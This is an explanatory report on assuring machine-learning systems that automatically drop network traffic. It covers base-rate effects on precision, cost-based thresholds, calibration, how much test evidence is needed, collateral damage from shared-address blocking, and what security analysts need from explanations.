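# Assuring machine-learning decisions that block network traffic

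## How a learned model comes to drop network traffic

A network operator is the person or organisation that runs a network and is responsible for its traffic, such as an internet provider or a university's computing department. Operators have always blocked some incoming traffic. In the older method, people write rules by hand, such as "refuse connections to this port", and a device applies them. With machine learning, engineers instead collect past traffic, label each piece as malicious or legitimate, and run a training algorithm that finds a function separating the two groups. This function, called the model, uses measurements of new traffic to classify it as malicious or legitimate.

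The operator decides what happens next. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the model raises an alert, and a security analyst compares it with other data and decides what to do. Some operators instead connect the model to the filter, which then blocks whatever the model flags. This is faster, but it risks wrong blocks, where the system flags legitimate traffic as malicious and stops it.

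### From packets to a verdict

Data crosses a network in packets. An observer can learn little from a single packet, so measuring equipment groups packets into flows. A flow is the set of packets that share the same source and destination addresses, source and destination ports, and protocol within a period of time (roughly, one exchange between two machines). The equipment keeps a table of flows in progress and updates the matching entry as each packet arrives. It closes the entry when the connection ends, when no packets have arrived for a set time (15 to 30 seconds on a busy network, according to Pekár and colleagues), or when the flow reaches a maximum age, typically 5 to 30 minutes.

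From the entry, software computes the model's numerical inputs, called features: duration, packet and byte counts, packet sizes, and the gaps between packets. None of these requires reading the contents, so the method still works on encrypted traffic. But the features come only from this record, which depends on settings that have nothing to do with attackers. A short timeout splits one long session into two odd-looking fragments. A router that samples one packet in every hundred to reduce its workload makes the gaps look longer and misses some short flows altogether. The finished record also comes too late to stop the flow it describes, so a block based on it can only stop the sender's later traffic.

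Amaral, Moro and Malheiro (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, built a system on a simulated network that covered every step from recording traffic to blocking it. They tested it with a SYN flood, in which one machine sends a server connection requests until the server is overloaded. Every 60 seconds the switch exported its flow records. Software merged the records that shared a source, destination and protocol, computed nine features (among them packets per second and the number of source ports), and passed them to a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which finds the most similar records in its training data and chooses the most common label among them. If the classifier chose "attack", the software sent the switch a blocking rule, without human approval, through the controller, the program that manages the network's switches. The switch then dropped the traffic.

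The system blocked the traffic 21 seconds after the flow records became available. Amaral and colleagues compare this with 27 seconds, the fastest reported time for an intruder to move from one machine to another. The comparison is generous to their system because collecting the records can take up to a minute more, and because a flood is a different kind of attack from an intruder working through a building's computers.

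In the test, the classifier sorted 30 records that it had not seen in training, 15 of them attacks and 15 normal. It caught every attack but also flagged one normal record, which is a false positive. It had no false negatives, which are attacks mistaken for normal traffic. The false positive rate, the share of legitimate traffic that a detector flags as malicious, was 1 in 15, or 6.7%. Precision, the share of flagged traffic that really is malicious, was 15 in 16, or 93.75%. Thirty records are weak evidence of how well the classifier performs, since one more false positive would have doubled the false positive rate. Half of the records were attacks, and the same false positive rate gives far lower precision where attacks are rare.

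Commercial detectors often return a score and leave the operator to choose a threshold. Cisco's firewalls include an Encrypted Visibility Engine (EVE) that judges encrypted connections without decrypting them. An administrator has to switch on blocking, and according to Cisco's *Configure Block Thresholds in EVE*, the firewall then by default blocks only connections that the engine rates as malware with at least 99% confidence. The administrator can lower this threshold, though Cisco advises against going below 50%. The 99% is the engine's own score, so the operator would have to measure whether 99 in 100 such connections really carry malware. The scores come from machine-learning models, which Cisco's *The Challenge of Encrypted Traffic Inspection* presents as an extra layer of defence, with decryption and inspection still preferable where possible.

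### Where the block happens

The simplest place to block traffic is a filter on a router or switch, as in the simulated flood. Such a filter typically matches packets by address, port and protocol, without inspecting their content.

A firewall at the border of a network usually checks traffic in two stages. Cisco's *Detecting Zero-days with SnortML White Paper* describes an access control engine that first permits or refuses each connection, and an intrusion prevention system that then searches the permitted traffic for attacks. SnortML adds a neural network to the second stage, alongside the signatures that match known attacks. This classifier examines the data in a web request. Cisco's *Detecting Zero Days with SnortML* (2024) explains that it returns the probability of an exploit, and that the operator can have the system raise an alert or block the traffic based on that probability. Unlike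 the flow classifiers, SnortML needs the contents of the request, so it can't examine encrypted requests until they are decrypted.

Scrubbing centres handle floods too large for the victim's own line. The operator diverts the traffic to a high-capacity site, which filters out the attack and forwards the rest. A web proxy sits between visitors and a website and handles whole requests, so it can pause a visitor and ask them to prove they are human.

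Dropping is the harshest of several possible actions, and they differ a good deal in what a mistake costs:

| Action | Effect on the traffic | What a legitimate user notices after a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Log | It passes, and the system keeps a record or raises an alert | Nothing |
| Challenge | It waits until the visitor passes a test | A delay, or a dead end for an honest program that cannot take the test |
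| Rate-limit | It passes up to a ceiling | Slowness |
| Divert | It takes a detour through further inspection | Usually little, perhaps some delay |
| Drop | It goes no further | The service seems to be down |

The last row covers several different actions. In slides for a training session, Cisco (2026) distinguishes dropping a single packet, blocking that packet and everything after it in the flow, and rejecting, which ends the session. Only rejecting sends the client a response, so users whose traffic is dropped or blocked have to guess what happened.

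Cloudflare, whose proxies handle traffic for a large share of the world's websites, gives each request a score from 1 (almost certainly a program) to 99 (almost certainly a person). The settings in Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots* block requests that score 1, challenge those that score 2 to 29, and let verified bots such as search-engine crawlers through. According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, a match with a known malicious fingerprint yields a 1, while the main learned model produces most of the scores from 2 upwards. Under these settings, therefore, outright blocks fall mainly on traffic that matches a known pattern, and a low score from the learned model mostly leads to a challenge. Customers can write stricter rules.

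Networks also take other drastic actions based on a model's output. Learned systems choose routes, a line of work traced in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026). They also select configurations in optical networks, where false positives may trigger unsafe configurations, according to *Explanation-Based Runtime Verification for Trustworthy ML-driven Optical Networks* (2026).

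### Why a drop is different from an alert

A mistaken alert takes some of an analyst's time, but it lets the analyst check the traffic before anything is blocked. Such checks are needed at Black Hat, a series of security conferences where trainers teach people to attack practice servers, so the network carries real attack traffic that is legitimate. SnortML was running at the Asian event in 2025, and Cisco's *Black Hat Asia 2025 Snort Machine Learning Triggered Investigation* recounts that its alerts led to several addresses in a training class and one on the general Wi-Fi, after which staff opened the events to see what had triggered them. At the American event that year, Cisco staff had to verify that attacks from the classrooms went only to the approved practice machines. A detector that flags this coursework has correctly recognised an attack, but blocking it would still be a mistake.

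When a model drops traffic, the drop takes effect before anyone reviews it, and that speed is often the reason for using one. Cloudflare (2026) reports that 90.6% of the network-layer attacks (floods aimed at links and machines rather than web pages) it mitigated in the first half of the year ended in under ten minutes, and that some record-breaking ones lasted 35 seconds. Cloudflare sells automatic protection, so it benefits from the conclusion that people are too slow. Still, an analyst who gets to the alert after ten minutes has missed about nine in ten of these attacks. This supports automation, but not necessarily machine learning, since fixed rules run just as fast. Mistaken drops also take effect immediately. If a model misjudges the traffic of a newly popular video-calling program, it can cut off every user of that program before the first complaint arrives.

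Dropping a flow also removes the evidence that would show the drop was wrong. When a flow goes through, what follows usually reveals what it was. For example, a customer logs in, buys something and leaves, and nothing breaks. When the filter drops the flow, the log holds only a truncated flow marked "malicious", which looks the same as a correctly blocked attack. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a similar problem in medicine. A model rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. Doctors who used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that produced the good outcomes. In both cases, acting on the prediction changes the outcomes needed to check it. If engineers later retrain a blocking model on its own log, its old mistakes also become training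 examples labelled as attacks.

Pekár and colleagues note that getting true labels for live traffic in real time is often infeasible, even for a model that only monitors traffic. Labels are even harder to get when the model blocks traffic.

### Trust, and why accuracy is not enough

When a customer complains about a block, the operator may want to know why the model made that decision. If the model is a small decision tree, which is a series of if/else conditions, someone can follow the branches. Large neural networks and ensembles of hundreds of trees are black-box models, which means people cannot readily follow how they get from input to decision and need a separate method to explain it. A local explanation gives the reasons for one particular decision, for example that the model flagged this flow for sending 900 packets a second from 200 different ports. A global explanation describes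 how the model decides across most of its inputs, for example that it flags almost anything above a certain packet rate, whatever the other features. Some models allow a reasonable local explanation but not a global one. A k-nearest-neighbours classifier can show the similar past records whose majority vote led to the block, but it has no general rule that a person could read.

The help desk needs local explanations, but whoever decides whether to turn on blocking at all needs global ones. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) argue in *AI/ML for Network Security* that local explanations are a poor substitute for global ones, because what they show depends on which decisions one happens to examine.

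Jacobs and colleagues also supply the definition of trust that this field uses, which is being "comfortable with relinquishing control" to a model. They take the idea from Lipton, who separates trust from accuracy. He points out that if trust only meant confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model would earn it automatically and nobody would need explanations. Someone about to give up control also cares which cases the model gets wrong. Two detectors might each misjudge one flow in ten thousand, with one spreading its errors over obscure traffic and the other making all of them on one hospital's nightly transfer of scans, which any technician would recognise. An operator would not treat the two alike, even though they are equally accurate.

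Lipton's own test is whether the model errs where people also err. If it does, handing over control loses nothing on average, but if it fails on cases that people find easy, keeping a person in charge may always have some benefit. This test needs some adjustment for blocking, because no person would have judged a 35-second flood. The realistic alternative to the model is a fixed rule or no block at all, so the model's errors should be compared with the errors of those options. The word "comfortable" is also a weakness in the definition, because it describes a state of mind, and an operator can be comfortable with a bad model. The definition identifies what the operator is deciding but doesn't specify what evidence would justify the decision.

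### Why operators have been slow to hand over control

Willinger, Gupta and colleagues observed in *A NetAI Manifesto (Part I)* (2023) that network operators had largely not adopted learned systems. They blame black-box models and the way researchers test them. The standard test is to hold back a random part of a dataset and score the model on it, which shows how the model handles similar data but gives almost no evidence of how it would handle a different network. Willinger and colleagues grant that a few wrong decisions do little harm in spam filtering, but in network security a wrong decision can mean lost revenue, a terminated contract or the shutdown of a service that a business depends on.

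Their evidence of distrust is mainly the lack of deployment, which could have other causes. Jacobs and colleagues, the same six researchers, give two. Privacy keeps most real traffic out of public datasets, and labelling the rest requires experts. In *Landing AI on Networks* (2022), Rossi and Zhang of Huawei, a network equipment maker, add legal liability. They would let AI take over manual work in the "fast loop" of network operation and keep people in the slow one. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) repeats the earlier worry that a model which performs well in a laboratory does not automatically behave safely in a production network.

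Learned blocking has become an ordinary product feature, though in limited forms. Cisco's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Use Case*, last updated in July 2025, presents the sequence of score, threshold and block as routine firewall set-up. SnortML ships with the same firewalls, but according to Cisco's *SnortML*, its first rule is on by default only in the Maximum Detection policy, the strictest of four. Under other policies, an administrator may have to change the action from "Disabled" to "Block". A manual does not show how many customers have used a setting. Cloudflare provides better evidence of routine use because it attributes most of its bot detections to its machine-learning engine, though this is the company's own claim and a detection may lead only to a challenge.

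Cloudflare also retrains that engine more often than it did its earlier models, which it released months or years apart. It warns customers that retraining can shift scores and advises them to review their rules periodically. An operator who carefully chose a threshold in the spring may be applying it to a different model's scores by autumn.

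## Deciding how many wrong blocks are acceptable

An operator who chooses a threshold also chooses how many legitimate flows to block. Whether that number is acceptable depends partly on how many attacks the same threshold blocks. The number of attacks blocked depends in turn on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is malicious.

### From an error rate to a count of wrong blocks

Suppose a network carries 100 million legitimate flows and 100,000 malicious ones a day. Its detector has a detection rate of 99%, so it flags 99,000 malicious flows a day. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags 100,000 legitimate flows. If the operator blocks every flagged flow, precision, the share of blocked flows that are malicious, is about 50%. With a false positive rate of 0.001%, the operator wrongly blocks 1,000 flows a day and precision is 99%.

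The general formula comes from the same counting. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate. The share of all traffic that is malicious and flagged is b × d, and the share that is legitimate and flagged is (1 − b) × f. So:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

This follows from Bayes' theorem. When attacks are rare, 1 − b is almost 1, so precision depends mostly on how f compares with b. If f equals b, precision is at most about 50%, even if the detector catches every attack.

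*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic statement of the problem. It describes a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. With perfect detection and a false positive rate of 0.001%, only 66% of alarms would be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces this to 58%, but raising the false positive rate to 0.1% reduces it to about 2%. Axelsson assumed these traffic figures rather than measuring them. He worried that staff who got about 100 false alarms a day for every two real ones would soon ignore them all. When a system blocks automatically, nobody has to read the alarms, so the 100 mistakes affect users instead.

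Precision measured in a test is therefore a poor guide to precision on a live network. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives a measured example from outside networking. One detector had a precision of 100% and 91% on two collections where most items belonged to the target class, but only 18.3% on a third where about a tenth did. Averaging the first two results would have predicted 95.5% for the third, while the formula predicts 17.7%, given the third collection's own base rate and detection rate. The formula corrects only for a change in base rate. If the false positive rate is also higher on the new network, as Willinger and colleagues would expect after a test on a random split of old data, the operator has to measure it again.

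Operators seldom know their base rate precisely, because they lack labels for live traffic. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which is about defences against faked voices and video, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. For the example network, still with 99% detection, the range might look like this:

| False positive rate | Wrong blocks a day | Precision with 10,000 malicious flows a day | With 100,000 | With 1 million |
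|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

The number of wrong blocks is the same across each row, so an operator who is unsure of the base rate can still limit the harm to legitimate traffic. The operator can also raise the base rate by using the detector in fewer places. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests checking only high-value decisions. On a network, that might mean letting the model block only connections to a frequently attacked login page. Fewer legitimate flows would then pass through the detector.

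### Setting a threshold from costs

The example kept detection at 99% while the false positive rate fell a hundredfold, which is optimistic because raising a threshold normally lowers both rates. Suppose a high threshold catches 90% of malicious flows with a false positive rate of 0.001%, and a low threshold catches 99% with a rate of 0.1%. On an ordinary day, the low threshold stops 9,000 more malicious flows and 99,000 more legitimate ones. It is the better choice only if missing one malicious flow does more harm than 11 wrong blocks.

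During a flood, the loose setting can become the better choice. If malicious flows rise to 10 million a day and legitimate traffic stays the same, the loose setting stops 900,000 more malicious flows, with the same 99,000 extra wrong blocks. It is then worth using if missing a malicious flow does more than about a ninth as much harm as a wrong block.

The harm from each kind of error also changes as a link fills. A link with spare capacity can carry one more malicious flow without much effect, but on a nearly full link every such flow pushes out legitimate traffic. A wrong block also does less harm on a full link, because some of the users it hits would have failed to connect anyway. It therefore makes sense to keep a setting that blocks more readily for use during floods, but switching to it automatically is risky. If the switch depends on how many flows the model flags, a burst of unusual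 legitimate traffic, such as when concert tickets go on sale, can trigger the setting and cause more of that traffic to be blocked. The measured load on the link is a trigger that depends less on the model, but ticket sales can also fill the link.

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single flow. Let p be the chance that the flow is malicious, W the cost of a wrong block and M the cost of a missed attack. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and letting the flow through has an expected cost of p × M. Blocking is cheaper when:

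p > W / (W + M)

If a wrong block and a missed attack do equal harm, the operator should block traffic that is more than 50% likely to be an attack. If a wrong block does 20 times as much harm as a missed attack, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. A milder action has a smaller W and so a lower threshold. This is a good reason to challenge doubtful visitors and block only near-certain attackers, as Cloudflare's suggested settings do.

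W and M are hard to determine. A single M for all attacks is not much use, because one flow in a flood of ten million does almost no damage, while one flow that carries a company's customer records to a thief does a great deal. An operator can set a separate threshold for each kind of attack, or set a limit on wrong blocks directly without stating W and M.

In *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection*, Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) describe a detector for floods in the networks of industrial plants. They directly set a budget, meaning the highest false positive rate they will accept, and then choose the threshold that catches the most attacks within it. They point out that any budget implies a cost ratio once one assumes a base rate, but that the budget is easier for an operator to state. With a budget of 1%, their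 detector missed 0.08% of the attack samples in one public dataset. On the example network, however, a 1% false positive rate would mean a million wrong blocks a day. Alemayehu and colleagues do not propose blocking. Their detector receives a copy of the traffic and raises alerts, and they note that an automated response would need its own hazard assessment.

Another option is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) argues that acting on every signal is costly when attackers are rare, that ignoring the signals makes the system useless, and that the operator should follow a waiting-time policy instead. A simple version would block a host only after the detector has flagged two of its flows. The two errors usually aren't independent, because whatever made the first flow look odd, such as an unusual backup program, makes the second look odd as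 well. The false positive rate therefore falls less than it would with independent errors, which would reduce a rate of 0.1% per flow to 0.0001% per pair. Waiting also can't stop an attack that succeeds with its first request.

### Why a score of 0.95 need not mean 95%

The cost rule requires p, the actual chance that a flow is malicious. The model returns a score between 0 and 1, which matches p only if the model is calibrated. For example, about 95% of the flows that a calibrated model scores at 0.95 are malicious. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that off-the-shelf classifiers are not guaranteed to be calibrated. Random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, are often over- or underconfident, according to *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026).

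A model calibrated on its training data gives wrong probabilities when the base rate of attacks changes. Suppose that half of the training flows were attacks. A calibrated score of 0.95 then means that the evidence has multiplied the even starting odds of an attack by 19. On the example network the odds start at 1 to 1,000, so the same evidence raises them to only 19 to 1,000, a probability of about 2%. An operator who blocked at 0.95, expecting 19 in 20 blocks to be correct, would find that about 49 in 50 blocks at that score were wrong.

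Balanced training of this kind is common. One component of Alemayehu and colleagues' detector is a decision tree trained with equal total weight on attacks and legitimate traffic, so its scores also reflect an even mix. This does no harm in their design, because a false positive budget only requires the model to rank attacks above legitimate traffic, but it matters when an operator compares the score with a threshold calculated from the consequences of wrong blocks and missed attacks.

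To check calibration, engineers take labelled flows that the model did not see in training and sort them into bins by score. They then plot each bin's average score against the share of its flows that were really malicious, which gives a reliability diagram. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that a perfectly calibrated model would produce a straight diagonal line. A common summary figure is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a bin's average score and its malicious share, weighted by the number of flows in each bin.

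Published errors for intrusion detectors vary widely. *Toward Autonomous and Efficient Cybersecurity* (2025) reports 0.30% for one earlier detector and 7.67% for another, a neural network. *Meta-Quantum Ensemble Framework for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports errors of 0.16% and 0.04% on two datasets, calculated with 15 bins, and takes them as a sign that the scores are reliable enough to guide automated responses.

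For a blocking decision, though, the operator should look only at the bins above the blocking threshold. An average over all traffic can hide errors there, because almost all live traffic is legitimate and scores near zero, so the low bins dominate. In the example with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the flagged flows make up 0.2% of the total. Suppose their scores average 0.95 but only half of them are malicious. This gap of 45 percentage points is a serious error for anyone who blocks on the score, but it adds only 0.09 percentage points to the expected calibration error.

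If the scores are off, engineers can correct them without retraining the model. Isotonic regression replaces each score with the value from a never-decreasing curve fitted to the observed shares. Sigmoid calibration uses a smooth S-shaped curve instead. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* fits both on one set of transactions and checks them on a later period, and a network operator should also test on later traffic. The data must have the same base rate as the live network, or the engineers must adjust for the difference. They also need to repeat the check whenever the vendor retrains the model.

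Calibration also describes groups of flows, not individual flows. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) notes that a well-calibrated model can give an easy case and a hard case the same score. If 95% of the flows in a calibrated bin are malicious, the other 5% can include every flow from one harmless program, and an operator who blocks the bin would block that program completely.

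### How much evidence a low rate needs

A false positive rate of 0.001% is one error in 100,000 legitimate flows, so a test on 10,000 flows would probably show no errors even if the true rate were several times higher. The required size follows from a short calculation. If the true rate is f and the flows are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n legitimate flows is (1 − f)^n. To rule out a rate of 0.001% or more with 95% confidence, the operator needs this chance to be at most 5%:

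(1 − 0.00001)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 300,000

If a test of n flows produces no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. A bound of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 flows if there are no errors, 474,000 if there is one, and 630,000 if there are two. The operator has to fix the size of the test beforehand, because adding flows until the results look good will pass too many bad detectors.

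The minimum test can also reject good detectors. One with a true false positive rate of 0.0005%, half the limit, would average 1.5 errors in 300,000 flows and have only a 22% chance of making none. An operator who wants to accept such a detector needs a larger test that allows some errors. By contrast, Amaral and colleagues tested only 15 normal records from their simulated network and found one error, which is compatible with a true false positive rate as high as 28%.

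Choosing the threshold from a sample introduces another error. Alemayehu and colleagues rank the scores of legitimate traffic and set the threshold so that the share above it just meets the false-positive budget. Because of chance variation in the sample, the true rate then exceeds the budget about half the time, even if the traffic has not changed. They correct for this by allowing fewer false positives in the sample. With 20,000 independent legitimate samples and a 1% budget, allowing 176 false positives instead of 200 reduces the chance of exceeding the budget to 5%.

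The example network carries 300,000 legitimate flows in under five minutes, so running the model in shadow mode, where it records what it would block without blocking anything, can collect its decisions on that many flows just as quickly. But someone still has to establish that the flows were legitimate, and flows recorded within the same five minutes are not all independent.

Flows from one host are alike because they come from the same programs, settings and habits. If a backup program opens 1,000 nearly identical connections a night, the model will probably pass all of them or flag all of them, so together they provide little more evidence than one. A standard approximation for the number of independent flows that a sample is worth is:

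effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of flows per host, and r measures how strongly errors on the same host are correlated, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all right or all wrong). Suppose the 300,000 flows come from 300 hosts with 1,000 flows each, and r is 0.1. The sample gives about as much information as 3,000 independent flows, so the upper bound on the false positive rate is about 0.1% instead of 0.001%. At a rate of 0.1%, half of all blocks on the example network would be wrong.

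When a test produces some errors, engineers can account for the dependence with a cluster bootstrap, one of the methods that Alemayehu and colleagues use. A computer repeatedly draws whole groups of related records at random, with replacement, and recalculates the error rate each time. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the rate is. This fails when the test shows no errors, because every redrawn sample has none either. The operator also can't estimate r from such a test. It is cautious to assume that r is 1 and count hosts instead of flows, but a university with 20,000 machines could then never show a rate below about 0.015%, however long it recorded traffic. Public datasets don't solve the problem, and one of the three that Alemayehu and colleagues examined was full of duplicate records.

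### Counting people and services

A limit on wrongly blocked flows does not control how the wrong blocks are distributed among users. All 1,000 wrong blocks a day in the example could fall on one clinic's appointment system, and the detector would still meet its 0.001% limit. An operator therefore also needs other limits, such as on how many people lose access and for how long, with separate limits for services that must not fail.

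The difference between counting flows and counting people is greatest when the filter blocks whole addresses. IPv4 addresses, the older type of internet address, ran short years ago, so many internet providers put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one public address, a practice called carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT). Suppose that one customer's machine in a thousand is infected and sends attack traffic. An address with a single customer has a 0.1% chance of sending an attack, while an address shared by 1,000 customers has a 63% chance. If an operator blocks every address that sends an attack, the shared addresses are far more likely to be blocked, and each of those blocks affects around 999 people whose machines are fine, even if the detector is right about every flow.

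In *One IP address, many users* (2025), Cloudflare researchers Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier to recognise shared addresses and compared how Cloudflare's systems and customers treated them. The company's learned bot score showed no bias against shared addresses, labelling on average 7% of requests from them as automated, versus 13.1% from other addresses. Yet shared addresses were rate-limited three times as often. Giotsas and Fayed think this is probably because an address with many users is more likely to trip customers' rules. They also found that providers in Africa rely on CGNAT more and put more users behind each address, so the harm probably falls more heavily on people in poorer countries. The paper is a company's account of its own product, and it does not show how many of the limited requests were legitimate.

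Websites also share addresses, so blocking one address can block unrelated sites. The largest measured cases come from efforts to stop illegal football streams. Under Italy's Piracy Shield, copyright holders report addresses and domain names, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes, with nobody checking the report first. The authorities don't publish the list. For *90th Minute* (2025), Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues used a leaked copy containing 10,918 addresses and checked it against a provider's lookup page. Among the working sites still affected, they confirmed by hand that 510 had nothing to do with streaming, including those of a car mechanic, a nunnery and an accountant. Blocks on 131 addresses accounted for 508 of these sites. The researchers could not classify another 804 sites, so the real number is probably higher. In February 2024, a block on one Cloudflare address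 made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy.

The harm was worse because it lasted so long, with domains staying affected for about 320 days on average. Sommese and colleagues also found hundreds of blocked addresses that their owners had since leased to other companies. A correct block can therefore become wrong when a different company starts using the address.

In Spain, a court authorised blocks on IP addresses linked to pirate streams during football matches. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a nonprofit that measures internet censorship through volunteers' devices, looked for connections that failed in Spain but worked from Germany. It then identified which of 9.2 million domains used the blocked addresses. OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* (2026) counts 554,507 domains blocked at some point. That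 total includes the pirate sites themselves and doesn't measure how many visitors failed to reach a site. In a single hour, blocks on 4 to 20 addresses affected more than 400,000 domains. About 90% of all the affected domains were on Cloudflare's main network, where thousands of websites can share an address. Most of the blocks ended soon after the match.

Neither football study mentions a learned model, but both are relevant to machine learning because the filter caused the damage, and a model connected to a filter that blocks by address would cause the same kind of damage. Address blocking is not always this harmful. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) examined security blocklists and found that the addresses on them mostly hosted a single domain, so the collateral damage was minimal. That result covers website addresses and does not apply to a CGNAT address shared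 by thousands of customers.

Shared addresses also change the rule for when to block. Blocking a single flow is justified when the detector is certain enough that the flow is malicious. But if 500 people share an address and one of them is an attacker, blocking the address cuts off the other 499, even when the detector is certainly right. The block is worthwhile only if the attack would do more harm than cutting them off. A flood heavy enough to take down a hospital's website might justify a ten-minute block, but few attacks would justify one lasting months, so the operator needs to set an expiry time along with the threshold. Most of the 499 keep their access if the filter can match individual flows or send a challenge to visitors it is unsure about.

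## What operators ask an explanation to tell them

A detector can stay within its limit on wrong blocks and still stop legitimate traffic every day. Staff then have to find out what happened, restore the connection and answer the customer. Many researchers expect explanations of the model's decisions to help with this. *Building Transparency in Deep Learning-Powered Network Traffic Classification* (2025), for example, presents a method that highlights the inputs that most influence a model's verdict, and argues that operators can use it to make informed decisions. Studies of working staff have found more mixed results. How useful an explanation is depends heavily on the job of the person asking, and several of the things staff want to know aren't about the model.

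Most of this evidence comes from security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's networks and computers for attacks. Their analysts spend much of the day on triage, deciding which alarms point to a real attack.

### What analysts dislike about their alarms

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC staff and interviewed 21 at seven centres, five of them in Britain. Fourteen survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms, and one interviewee put the share at 99%. But the analysts interviewed blamed most of these alarms on "benign triggers", where the tool correctly matches its pattern but the activity is legitimate. For example, one customer sold a product called a drop table, apparently a piece of furniture. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set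 off an alarm for a database attack.

An explanation that highlighted the words "drop table" would have been accurate, but an analyst would still have needed to know what the customer sold. Another analyst investigated a surge of connections from a customer to an unfamiliar company before learning that the customer had just bought that company. Facts like these come from asset lists, network diagrams and conversations with the customer.

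Analysts also distrusted alarms from closed commercial tools, which may offer one sentence of description while the vendor keeps the logic secret. They then had to inspect the raw packets, which encryption can make unreadable. They had more respect for alarms they had designed themselves for a particular network, using several sources of data. These alarms are more accurate, easier to understand and under the analysts' control, so it is unclear from the interviews which of these advantages made analysts respect them more.

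Only two of the 20 survey respondents used machine-learning tools. *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2023) reports hour-long interviews about such tools with 18 security practitioners. Seven were managers and only two were analysts; the rest were engineers, developers, researchers and a penetration tester, who attacks systems with permission to find weaknesses. Their main complaint about these tools was false positives. One manager said that customers frustrated by them throw the tool out at once. Missed attacks rarely had that effect, because other tools might catch them.

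Thirteen interviewees described machine-learning tools as hard to use, partly because nobody could say why a tool had flagged something. They didn't think hand-written rules always solved this problem. One manager described staff hunting for a rule's author to ask what its alarm meant.

Mink and colleagues then described four kinds of explanation: the features that most influenced the verdict, the history of the flagged object, similar past cases, and the model's confidence. Between 14 and 16 of the 18 expected each kind to be helpful. Ten wanted explanations so they could check whether the model was working correctly, and nine so they could understand the event, such as who was attacking and what to do next. Nobody thought a confidence score would help them understand the event. Mink and colleagues say that research on explanations has concentrated on checking the model and has done much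 less to help staff understand events.

### What happened when analysts could use explanations

People in an interview are partly guessing how they would use a tool. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) instead recorded what 11 incident handlers at a large company did. The handlers already had a model that labelled files as malicious or benign. The researchers, mostly from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, added a chart of the ten features that had most influenced each label. They logged the handlers' clicks for 36 days before adding the chart and 43 days after.

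The model triggered 2,834 alerts in that time, and the handlers escalated 17 of them for deeper investigation. They opened the old explanation display for two of the nine cases escalated before the change, and the new chart for two of the eight escalated after it. A survey about trust went to all 11 handlers, and one replied.

The chart was inside a folded menu in a separate program, and some of the handlers had missed the training, so the study was partly a test of the chart's placement. Seventeen cases are also far too few to measure whether explanations improve decisions. But Nyre-Yu and colleagues came to think they had misunderstood the handlers' job. The handlers had to decide whether a file was dangerous, and they could look at the file itself and at several other tools. Working out why one of many detectors had classified the file as it did was a slow way to decide.

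The three people who maintained the models were more interested in explanations. They searched for wrong predictions, decided which cases to add to the training data and thought about new features. They asked for the model's confidence, a plain definition of each feature, a ranking of features across the whole model, similar past cases, and the part of the file that had triggered a feature. Most of this helps someone judge or repair a model, though seeing the part of the file that triggered a feature would also save an incident handler some time.

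Staff can also misread a model's output even when it comes with an explanation. Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, watched six US Navy analysts use two machine-learning tools on a test network of about 1,000 addresses while the research team attacked it. One tool, Situ, scores network flows by how unusual they are. The researchers explained these scores beforehand and took questions, but only one analyst later claimed to understand how Situ calculated them. Some analysts took "unusual" to mean "malicious".

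On average, 57% of the activity that an analyst reported as malicious with Situ was harmless. The figure was 28% for the other tool, which looks for malicious files and rates them from 1 (benign) to 10 (malicious). Each analyst reported only a handful of findings, so the size of the gap is uncertain. It is still a reason for caution about blocking traffic based on an anomaly score, since a new backup service and a data thief can both look highly unusual.

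### Three jobs and their questions

An engineer who approves a model, an operator on call at night and a member of the support staff need different evidence:

| Who asks | Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer approving the model | What does it rely on? | A global explanation |
| | Where will it fail? | Past error rates for each kind of traffic |
| On-call operator | What is it blocking? | Live counts and samples of the raw traffic |
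| | Who is affected? | The block log, matched to customer records |
| | How do we undo it? | A rollback control that staff have tried out beforehand |
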